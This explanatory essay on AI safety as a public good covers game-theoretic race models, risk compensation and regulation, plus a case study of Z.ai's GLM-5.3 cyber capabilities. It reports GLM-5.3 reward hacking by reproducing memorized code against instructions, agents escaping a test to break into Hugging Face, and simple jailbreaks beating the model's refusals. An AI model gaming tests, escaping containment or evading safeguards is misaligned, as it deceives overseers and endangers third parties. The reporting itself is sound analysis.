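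The economist Michael Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that accounts of weakest-link goods often overlook people's ability to protect themselves. Hirshleifer's main example was a low-lying island where each resident builds part of the sea wall, and water coming over the lowest part floods everyone. Brooks imagines a square island divided between two neighbours. A worried neighbour can stay dry whatever the other does by walling off her own half, which takes a wall as long as three sides of the island. The other neighbour can then use the inner wall and build only two more sides' worth. Together they build five sides' worth of wall, when four would have protected the whole island.

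The same is true of some defences against AI misuse. A hospital can secure its own network even if other hospitals neglect theirs, but it may spend more than it would in a shared scheme. A household would find it much harder to protect itself from an engineered pandemic, and perhaps no one could protect themselves from an AI system that had taken control of governments and industry. The weakest-link rule therefore applies most strongly to harms that spread and that people can't keep out on their own.

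Defence is also a public good, so those who could supply it may supply too little. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that resilience benefits many people while the burden falls on the few who must slow down or keep emergency capacity in reserve. He thinks even measures that prevent 99% of failures are unlikely to contain everything. The case for prevention still holds, but his argument means the halving in the example won't happen just because it would be worth the money.

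### Weakest link or best shot?

Writers on AI safety have used these rules to decide what kind of cooperation it needs. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, applied the economist Scott Barrett's classification in an essay that assumed governments would lead the development of superhuman AI. The essay considered technical problems, such as giving a system good values and keeping it under control, in isolation and classed solving them as a "single best effort" good, Barrett's name for a best shot. It compared this to defending the Earth against an asteroid, which one country might do for its own sake, protecting everyone else too.

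But the essay treated only part of AI safety that way. According to the essay, safety also requires countries not to race one another or seize the technology's benefits for themselves. Barrett calls this kind of good "mutual restraint", and his examples include not using nuclear weapons. Where a single breach could cause the catastrophe, mutual restraint is very close to a weakest-link problem.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, Concordia AI and other institutions, applies the three rules to different parts of AI safety rather than choosing one for the whole. Agreed standards for safety tests need contributions from many participants. A breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as specified) would be a best shot, because everyone could use it. Basic safety skills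 and monitoring follow the weakest-link rule, since unsafe development in any country could endanger the others. The researchers compare this to disease control, where one country's outbreak can cross borders.

The best-shot view is most convincing while nobody has a safety method that works. If ten developers each have a 20% risk because none of them knows how to control its systems, the total risk is 89.3%. If one of them finds a method that reduces its risk to 1%, and eight others adopt it, the total falls to 26.9% even though the tenth ignores it. Spreading existing practice could not have done as much, because no existing practice was effective. If a safe system also sold well, competitors could no longer use the excuse that safety is unaffordable, and governments could then require the method. A single developer could also produce convincing evidence of a danger that the others had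 dismissed.

The weakest-link view starts from the remaining 26.9%, most of which now comes from the tenth developer. Further improvements to the method won't reduce that developer's risk unless it adopts them. A safe system also doesn't necessarily cancel out an unsafe one. People are easy to kill and extinction is irreversible, so defenders may have to stop every attack.

These arguments are compatible if they apply to different stages of the problem. Discovery matters most until a solution exists, and then adoption does. Work on misuse has largely reached the adoption stage, because developers already know how to train models to refuse harmful requests and how to monitor customers. Alignment is at an earlier stage, where a discovery could still reduce the risk from many developers at once.

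### What would have to be measured

To decide which stage a particular danger has reached, researchers would first need to know roughly how many developers could cause it, and whether the careful ones together pose more or less risk than the least careful ones. In the first example, it would be enough to know whether there were closer to ten careful developers or a hundred.

Even rough figures are hard to obtain. Leigh points out that about one house in 300 catches fire each year, so insurers can work out a price from long experience. Catastrophes that have never happened have no such record, so estimates rely on sparse evidence, models and expert judgement. It is also unclear how much adopting a published method reduces a developer's risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but evidence of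 their long-term effectiveness is limited. The halving in the examples could be far too generous or too cautious.

Other quantities are easier to measure. Researchers can try the same attack on many developers' models to see how often the models fail together. They can count the developers who have access to a model with a particular dangerous ability, and test whether the best available defences stop an attack that uses that ability. They can also compare how long defenders need with how long they have. If most organisations take a year to install a repair, and attackers can download a model that exploits the flaw after six months, many computers will still be vulnerable at that point, however quickly the best developer found the repair.

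## How developers respond when safety becomes cheaper or more common

A developer that adopts a cheaper safety method may become safer, or it may feel able to release a more dangerous AI system and end up no safer than before. Its rivals will react too. Models of these reactions give different answers about whether spreading safety methods lowers the total risk, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what a developer wants and what constrains it.

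### Rivals who compete by loosening restrictions

The model in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) is the least encouraging for anyone hoping to persuade most developers. Several developers build versions of the same risky technology and compete for a prize, such as a market or a military advantage. Each chooses how loosely to restrict its own version, which for AI could mean how much the system may do on its own. At some level of looseness, which nobody knows in advance, the technology causes a catastrophe that destroys everyone. The risk therefore depends only on the loosest developer, as under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, but here looser restrictions also make a developer more likely to win the prize.

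Call developer i's looseness xᵢ, and let F(x) be the chance of catastrophe when the loosest developer chooses x. If there is no catastrophe, developer i wins the prize with probability

xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α),

where N is the number of developers and α measures how much a small advantage counts. When α is 3, a developer that is 5% looser than its only rival wins 54% of the time. When α is 30, it wins 81% of the time. A catastrophe is worth −1 to each developer, losing is worth 0, and winning is worth πᵢ. A developer with a πᵢ of 0.1 would accept one extra percentage point of catastrophe risk in return for ten extra points of winning.

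All the developers end up with equally loose safety standards, even if some fear catastrophe much more than others. The loosest developer determines the risk of catastrophe, so a stricter developer lowers its own chance of winning without reducing that risk. It therefore loosens its standards to match the loosest developer's.

The remaining question is whether anyone wants to go further. Going further raises the risk for everyone, including the developer that does it, and the most tempted is the one that values winning most. If that developer is content to stay put, so are all the others. The common level therefore depends on the most reckless developer's valuation, π, and on nobody else's. For that developer to gain nothing from loosening slightly, the following must hold:

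(N − 1)/N² × απ/(1 + π/N) ≤ ε

The left side measures the temptation to loosen. The right side, ε, is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when the loosest developer becomes 1% looser. If the chance of catastrophe, p, rises in proportion to looseness, ε equals p/(1 − p).

With two developers, α at 3 and π at 0.1, the left side is 1/4 × 0.3/1.05, or 0.071, so p must be at least 6.7%. At any lower risk, the most reckless developer would still gain by loosening a little, and the other would follow. With four developers, the left side is 3/16 × 0.3/1.025, or 0.055, so p must be at least 5.2%.

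That condition rules out only small steps. With four developers, a larger step can benefit a developer even when a small one doesn't, because a developer needs a clear lead to beat three equal rivals. The table gives the lowest risk at which no step of any size is beneficial.

| | Two developers | Four developers |
|---|---|---|
| A small lead matters little (α = 3) | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| A small lead matters a lot (α = 30) | 41.7% | 39.1% |

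The lower row is alarming because every developer in it considers catastrophe at least ten times as bad as winning is good. If α is high enough, nobody imposes any restrictions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are usually more dangerous when small leads are more decisive.

In this model, persuading every developer except the most reckless one doesn't reduce the risk, and the persuaded developers don't stay careful. Suppose the most reckless of four developers has a π of 0.1, the other three have a π of 0.02, and α is 3. The risk is 5.3%. It stays at 5.3% if a campaign persuades the three to care half as much about winning, but falls to 1.1% if the campaign instead lowers the most reckless developer's π to 0.02.

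A shared, published standard might still help developers settle on the safest stable outcome. Polborn follows Hirshleifer in treating that outcome as the natural one for players to choose, but total recklessness is always possible too, because no developer gains by holding back if it expects the others to drop all restrictions. Even then, the standard couldn't bring developers below the level of risk that the most reckless will accept.

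The result relies heavily on the assumption that a single unknown danger level applies to everyone, so a developer that loosens its standards to match its rival adds no risk of its own. If each developer could cause a separate accident, a careful one would have a reason to stay careful whatever the others did. Polborn also assumes that loosening costs nothing. When it requires expensive investment, developers that care much less about winning may not loosen as far as the most eager one.

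Polborn finds that more competitors make the outcome safer, because each extra rival makes a small lead less likely to win and so weakens the temptation to sacrifice safety for one. This finding needs similar caution, since *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports the opposite tendency in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

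### Risk compensation

Polborn's model holds the technology's own danger fixed. But when a new method makes the technology safer, developers may use it more dangerously, just as drivers may go faster in a car with better brakes. Economists call this risk compensation.

This can happen even when a developer has no rivals. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *notes on risk compensation* describes a single developer deciding how capable a system to release. The chance of survival falls with the system's capability, C, and rises with the amount of safety work others have already done, S. The essay sets this chance at e^(−C/S), where e is about 2.718. If everyone survives, the developer gets C plus a constant, k, the value of life without the system; otherwise it gets nothing.

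The developer's best choice of capability is S − k, up to the maximum it could use. The table shows the results when k is 1 and that maximum is 3.

| Safety work | Capability released | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

At first, safety work makes matters worse, because it leads the developer to release something it would otherwise have held back. Once the developer is releasing everything it wants to, it can't respond to further safety work by releasing more, so that work only helps. Aviation followed a similar pattern. Hardly anyone would fly if planes crashed as often as the first prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more crashes by making flying popular. Later improvements made each flight much safer.

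The essay doesn't claim that AI developers behave this way. Its author expects the offset to be only partial in most fields, since safety efforts that have been measured usually do some good and people take time to adjust. One commenter objected that developers already showed little restraint, so better safety couldn't reduce it much. The author largely agreed about the present but thought developers could show more restraint as systems became more dangerous. That may already be happening, as several heads of American AI companies have since backed a call to slow down.

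In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states racing to use a risky technology. Each state can use its most capable version, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. A disaster harms both states. Losing the race is also bad, and "enmity" is the size of that loss.

In the low-enmity example, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster, one state is ahead, and each use of the weaker version of the technology carries a 5% risk of disaster. If the risk per use of the most capable version is above about 20%, both states can hold back from using it. Between about 17% and 20%, they use it only if the state that is behind catches up. Below about 17%, both use it at every stage. A safety method that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% therefore raises the total risk, because the states start using the most capable version. Cutting the risk from 16%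 to 5% lowers the total, because both states were already using that version.

Greater enmity makes states less willing to hold back, which raises the total risk but also makes a given safety improvement more likely to reduce that risk. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share a small safety advance until it is large enough to make a substantial difference, or work on making a weaker version of the technology safer so that states choose it. They don't recommend secrecy in general.

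A newer model suggests that the kind of safety work matters. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to develop while the highest safe level of capability rises steadily. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm exceeds that level. When the safe level rises faster, mutual restraint is easier to sustain because a firm that stays within it gives up less growth. With the profit figures from the paper's illustrations and a constant disaster rate of 0.15 per unit of time, lasting restraint is impossible if the safe level rises at 50% of the firms' top speed, but possible if it rises at 90%.

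Making it less dangerous to exceed the safe level has the opposite effect, because the firms race when the risk is low enough. A method that lets developers safely build a more capable system may therefore encourage restraint, while one that only reduces the harm from recklessness may encourage a race. Many real methods probably do both to some degree.

### Safe enough to release, or obedient to the wrong owner

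A modest safety improvement is riskier still because a developer bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call this the dangerous valley problem in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. A badly aligned system is too dangerous for even a selfish developer to release, and a very well aligned one is safe enough for everybody. Releasing a system between these extremes can be worthwhile for the developer but bad for society.

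Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model would earn its developer $10 million and benefit society by $20 million in all, while a catastrophe would cost the developer $50 million and society $1 billion. The developer will release the model if the risk of catastrophe is below 20%, but society benefits on average only if the risk is below 2%. At a risk of 25%, the developer would not release the model. A method that lowers the risk to 15% makes release profitable but gives society an expected net loss of $130 million. If the method lowered the risk to 1%, both would gain. A developer may also make society worse off by mistake, because it overestimates how well the method works.

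Guest and colleagues suggest that governments could license risky releases, and that developers could secure their weights so that fewer people can decide on a release alone. Licensing would help only with developers that are required to have a licence.

Their other concern is what they call the bad principal problem. If a developer intends harm, better alignment makes the system more useful to them and less likely to act against them. A government that wanted to watch and suppress its population would benefit from this. The problem doesn't arise when a customer tries to misuse a well-meaning company's model, since a model aligned with the company would refuse. But anyone who retrains a model's weights to serve their own aims becomes its new principal.

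This complicates Karnofsky's advice to share safety techniques widely. A better way to filter dangerous requests is of little use to a criminal, but a better way to make an agent reliably follow its owner's instructions could help a criminal as much as anyone else. Guest and colleagues still think alignment work is very valuable overall and that governments and developers can manage both problems.

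### Developers with a fixed safety budget

Safety methods that require less sacrifice have a much better effect on a developer that has already decided how much it will give up for safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes such a developer as having a safety budget, which it can spend in money, computing power, delay or lost performance. Outsiders can try to increase the budget, or they can invent methods that achieve more safety within it.

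A hypothetical developer has a model with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. It can use several independent safety measures, each of which halves the remaining risk and slows its work by 2%. The developer will accept a 4% slowdown, so it uses two measures and reduces the risk to 5%. If researchers halve the slowdown from each measure, the developer can use four within the same limit, and the risk falls to 1.25%.

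Risk compensation is absent here because the developer uses the entire saving for more safety. A developer that instead aimed for a risk of 5% would still adopt two measures, keep the other 2% as extra speed, and leave its risk unchanged.

Redwood Research gives two cases in which the fixed budget is realistic. One is a "rushed reasonable developer", which takes the danger seriously but feels unable to slow down much, perhaps because it has a one-year lead over a competitor and thinks losing that lead would be disastrous. The other is a developer that cares little about catastrophe but will make concessions to worried employees up to some limit. If those employees choose the concessions, they will pick the measures that reduce risk most for the least trouble.

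The model fails when the developer is trying to satisfy people who can't tell which measures work. A company under pressure from poorly informed staff, the public or a regulator will choose whatever pleases them at the lowest cost. It may then pass over a cheaper and more effective method because that method is hard to explain or verify. Redwood Research thinks this situation is at least as likely to matter, and its author now puts more weight on getting companies to make larger sacrifices.

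### Visible norms

When most developers follow a safety practice openly, the few that don't may lose customers, recruits or political support. In Polborn's model, such a penalty would make it less attractive to be the least careful developer, so developers could sustain a stricter common level of safety. But the penalty has to matter to the most reckless developer and be hard to escape by working in secret. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for some time before deploying them.

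An experiment gives some support to the idea that one competitor's restraint encourages restraint in others. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people in a game of repeated choices between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and a safe choice by the opponent made them more likely to switch to safe development. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference.

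Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence was weaker and depended on how the researchers analysed it. Similarly, in Stafford and colleagues' model, when enmity is high, a state that is behind but still capable of winning may gamble on a technology that it would use more cautiously if it caught up. A norm that slows careful developers gives those behind them a better chance of catching up, but one that only the leaders are able to follow may leave the others more desperate.

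The experiment only loosely resembles the AI industry, because the players were individuals in a short game and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for the effect of the opponent's behaviour only after their preregistered predictions had failed. The result is a reason to test whether companies copy each other's restraint, but it is weak evidence that they do.

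### Weak rules for one part of the supply chain

Making safety compulsory for only some firms can also change how much the others invest in it. In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), one company builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use. Both can invest in the model's safety, safer products earn more, and the companies share the revenue. A regulator then sets a minimum safety level for the second company only.

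In the paper's worked example, the finished product has a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. A required minimum of 0.49 lowers the final level to 0.49, because the general-purpose company knows that its partner must reach the minimum, so it can cut its own effort and leave the partner to make up the difference. If the two split the revenue equally, the general-purpose company cuts its contribution from 0.25 to zero. Under the same split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and one just above 0.375 lowers its safety by about a quarter.

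A strict enough minimum avoids the problem, as do suitable rules for both companies. With a minimum of 0.5 for the general-purpose company and 1 for its partner, the final safety level doubles, and both companies earn more than without regulation. Without regulation, each would like the other to invest more but can't rely on a promise to do so.

The two companies in this model are partners, so the result doesn't show that regulating careful frontier developers makes their unregulated rivals less safe. The proof also requires them to share revenue, so it doesn't apply to a company that gives its weights away and has no income from later products to protect. The opposite kind of reliance, in which downstream developers leave safety to their suppliers, may be more common today.

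### Which assumptions fit which developers

Small software teams come closest to having a fixed safety budget. They are short of staff and time, aren't competing for a decisive prize, and rarely hold a product back for fear of catastrophe. If a check that used to take a week now takes an hour, they can do it and have time for another.

Well-funded companies in a hurry are harder to classify, and one company may fit different models at different times. A few worried employees with a small share of its computing power have a fixed budget. If the company is holding back a finished AI model until its tests look better, a modest improvement could lead it to abandon that restraint and release the model. If its leaders believe that a month's lead will decide the whole contest, they are close to the lower row of the table for Polborn's model, and they will match whatever their least careful serious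 rival does.

Risk compensation is mainly a problem with careful developers. A careless company that already releases everything it can build can't respond to a safety method by becoming less cautious, so the method would have the most straightforward benefit there, if the company adopted it.

A norm may have little effect on developers who oppose refusals on principle, since standing out is a selling point for them. Hundreds of web applications already advertise that their models are uncensored. Most hobbyists have no prize to win and no revenue to share with the company whose model they modify, so neither Polborn's model nor the one by Laufer and colleagues describes them well.

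Criminals and hostile states are examples of the bad principal problem. A state racing a rival also stands to gain from winning, so it may respond to the rival's restraint in a way that a criminal gang would not.

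## How far voluntary sharing has spread, and the case of GLM-5.3

Many developers have publicly promised to adopt some safety practices, so outsiders can check whether they followed through. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Zhipu AI, a Chinese company now called Z.ai.

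Each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The framework sets out which risks from a model the company would consider intolerable, how it will test for them and what it will do if a model comes close to posing them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below an intolerable level.

By the end of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 companies with such a framework, all of them signatories. Eight other signatories, including Z.ai and the French company Mistral, were not on its list. Some of the eight weren't training frontier models, so their lack of a framework matters less. Having a framework also doesn't guarantee good conduct. xAI published a draft of its framework in February 2025 but released Grok 4 five months later without a system card.

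In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (Z.ai), signed a separate set of commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers and be more open about their safety work, but did not commit to publishing limits beyond which they would stop. Z.ai had therefore made safety promises at home and abroad well before it built GLM-5.3.

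Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish frameworks, so counting frameworks is now a worse measure of voluntary spread. Both lists also cover only companies with a public reputation to protect. Even if every such company signed, the lists would leave out the hobbyists and criminals who run uncensored models.

### Grades for company practice

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, asks outside experts to grade companies' safety practices from A to F for its AI Safety Index. Six companies appear in both the December 2024 and December 2025 editions.

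| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | D | D |
| xAI | D− | D |
| Meta | F | D− |

The average rose, but the gap between the leaders and the rest widened. If a C is worth two points and a D one, with a third of a point for each plus or minus, the top three companies gained about two-thirds of a point on average and the bottom three about one-third. The lowest grade improved from F to D−. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which the first edition didn't cover, also received a D− in December 2025.

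These grades are a rough guide, because the institute changed its questions between editions and rewards disclosure, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly. The grades also predate GLM-5.3. But they give little support to the idea that the weaker companies were catching up merely because the leaders had published their methods. Losing control of AI systems more capable than people was the danger that worried Yudkowsky and Karnofsky most, and no company received more than a D for its plans to prevent it.

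### Z.ai delays its weights

Z.ai's grade did not change between the two editions, but its behaviour changed in 2026. On August 14 it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished its security assessments and strengthened the model's safeguards. Z.ai said the delay was because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that selected launch partners would have access first, and that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions.

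The plan closely resembled one of Anthropic's. In April, Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. According to Fasano and colleagues, the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai announced a similar programme, Open Source Shield, to audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to its model.

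Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety publicly as the reason for delaying open weights. He saw this delay as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open-weight models.

Z.ai's reason for waiting two weeks was newer than the wait itself. UK AISI and CAISI noted that Moonshot AI had launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, 11 days later. The two institutes published an assessment of the model during that gap. Z.ai's wait was only slightly longer, but the company had now acknowledged that a model's hacking ability could be a reason to wait.

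Z.ai also published more about what its model could do. When it released GLM-5.2 in June, it reported no results from tests of cyber ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For GLM-5.3, it published scores on two cybersecurity tests and compared them with those of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a stronger successor to Mythos Preview that is also restricted to vetted organisations. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

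Those figures were both a warning about the model and an advertisement for it. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenger to Mythos and argued that small security teams and open-source programmers should have tools as good as those of a few large companies. A company has a motive to publish a dangerous-capability test when a high score attracts customers, but it has less reason to publish a test of how easily people can misuse the model.

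The delay also came after the training that did most to create the danger. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai improved it through further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the model practised cyber tasks in controlled environments to get better at finding vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that the model's skill at building attacks grew more than Z.ai had intended, because the training rewarded it for exploiting flaws. Leaving out some of that training might have reduced the risk more than two weeks of checks, but it would also have made the model less useful to defenders.

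Z.ai's restrictions were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while those of the full model were still unavailable. The company acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or changed the full model once its weights were public.

### How well the released model can attack

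Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, and outside testers reported their findings over the next two months. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The difference is too small to show which model is better, but the results suggest that anyone could now download a model with an ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release less than five months earlier.

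Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells access to closed models and alarm about open ones could bring it customers or lead to rules that burden rivals such as Z.ai. But it wasn't alone in finding GLM-5.3 unusually capable. CAISI published an assessment on September 17, twelve days before Anthropic's. The agency judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks to date and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). CAISI isn't disinterested either, since it belongs to a government competing with China over AI.

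Japan's AI Safety Institute has less at stake, and its results support the same conclusion. It tested GLM-5.3 on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, which all involve known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model submits its code to a tool, which runs it and records what the attack achieves. The highest of the 16 possible points is for arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any program the attacker chooses. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), gives the results.

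| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 16 | 3.37 | 5.22 | 8.34 |
| Tasks at the most serious level | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Tasks in the top three of five levels | 5 | 19 | 31 |

GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution in seven of its eight best results. An attempt at all 41 tasks cost about $679, or less than $17 per task. CAISI had given the model a higher score, about 9.8 points, but CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese testers generally made one. Z.ai's own figure of 54.4% is equivalent to 8.7 points, so the company seems to have reported its model's ability fairly on this test.

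The Japanese institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion. In its first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points, well below its predecessor. The testers checked the records and found that the model had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that affected how the model reasoned, ran the test again and got a score almost 14 times as high. A developer could copy the practice of testing for dangerous abilities but lack the skill or patience to investigate an odd result, and so report in good faith that a dangerous model is harmless.

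The institute's earlier work shows how quickly such findings go out of date. On October 2 it reported, based on tests of GLM-5.2, that advanced attack skills had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available to download for about a month. The institute published its new results on October 30.

None of this proves that GLM-5.3 can take over an ordinary person's computer. The test runs V8 without the other protections in a real browser, and the flaws were already public, so the model may have seen descriptions of them or even working attacks during training. Such familiarity can matter a great deal. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on its memory of the code in about 80% of the successful runs that the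 researchers examined. Irregular had seen closed models do this too.

GLM-5.3's performance on Irregular's other test is harder to explain by memorization, because the test required whole attacks on simulated networks. The model completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It got into protected services, moved through the networks and coordinated its work across several machines. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios in a similar but not identical test, so the best closed model was still far ahead.

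### How well its safeguards held

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 provides a baseline for judging whether Z.ai's safeguards improved. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, and publicly known jailbreaks did not change that much. But it never refused during 10 ExploitBench tasks in which CAISI asked it to build attacks. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but far more often than American ones. Z.ai was therefore using some form of refusal training by June, and it was better than that of some Chinese competitors.

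Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Of these protections, only the training comes with the downloaded weights.

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison matters to an attacker choosing between the two, but it doesn't show how much effort each company put into refusal training, because Anthropic can also use filters that its customers can't switch off.

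Only Anthropic has published the exact range of 64% to 100%, so its commercial interest matters more here than it does for claims about the model's attack skills. But Irregular's result supports the general finding. Its researchers used the weights Z.ai officially released, without first removing any refusals, and the model refused none of the 13 attack scenarios.

Comparing the two models gives no sign that the extra two weeks made the released weights safer. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit tasks, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attacks. The tests were different, and Z.ai may have fixed problems that neither test would detect. But if refusals had improved substantially, GLM-5.3 should have refused at least a few times in 13 attempts to attack a network.

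In a separate test, GLM-5.3 also repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the right answer, even though Irregular had explicitly told it not to. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system achieves the measured result by breaking the rules of the task. Z.ai had followed a recognised safety practice by looking for this behaviour during training and trying to prevent it, but this only partly worked. The violations were harmless in a test, but similar behaviour would be more worrying in an agent with access to a company's computers.

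### Whether the release caused serious harm

Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems, so keeping a model's weights private had not prevented that attack.

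*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that such alarm might exceed the threat, citing the joint American and British tests of Kimi K3. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models, with their outer safeguards switched off, did so in an average of 20. Kimi K3's overall score was 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

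The Kimi K3 result was good evidence that leading open-weight models still lacked an important attack skill in July. It soon stopped being reassuring, because GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution seven times in the Japanese test. The July assessment also didn't find better safeguards at Moonshot. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks when the testers asked, so its weaker results came from a lack of skill.

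Nathan Lambert made a stronger objection in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, the October 6 post in which he noted how little had visibly changed since the release of GLM-5.3's weights. He argued that opponents of open models had in effect made a falsifiable prediction that the current models would cause new and substantial harm by crippling computer infrastructure, and he thought this prediction was likely to fail.

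Later that month, Lambert looked back at the earlier warnings and found some strong ones. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos. Anthropic had written only that the consequences of such skills spreading "could be severe". The evidence by early October counted against the more dramatic warning, at least in the short term. It counted less against Anthropic's, which set no date and is compatible with a gradual increase in thefts and disruption.

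A lack of known attacks is also less informative for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because nobody can monitor what people do with GLM-5.3 on their own machines, and victims may never learn which model an attacker used. Some attackers were already using open models before GLM-5.3 was released. In August, researchers at the security company Dream reported that an automated attack on Taiwan's government had used open-source AI agents.

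Some people called the month "Black October" because of the wave of critical software flaws that later made Lambert nervous. The wave does not clearly support the warnings, because attackers and defenders both search for flaws, and both can use closed models as well as open ones. More disclosures could mean that defenders are finding problems before criminals do. Lambert took reports of strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, although a strained team has less capacity if a larger attack follows.

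GLM models have also helped defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping investigate, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical, including some in the core of the Linux operating system. Finding these flaws is beneficial if the software's owners repair them. A complete assessment of the release would weigh these benefits against the harm, but nobody has reliable figures for either.

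### Which practices reached Z.ai

The practices that Z.ai adopted were mostly ones it could follow without giving up its business of publishing capable models.

| Practice | What Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 | Effect after the weights were public |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing dangerous-capability tests | Released two cyber scores, having released none for GLM-5.2 | Defenders still had the warning |
| Giving vetted defenders early access | Held the weights back for about two weeks | Repairs already made remained useful |
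| Screening and monitoring use | Added both | None on private machines |
| Training the model to refuse | Said it had strengthened this | Little resistance in outside tests |
| Keeping the most dangerous weights private | Did not adopt this | Anyone could copy and change the model |

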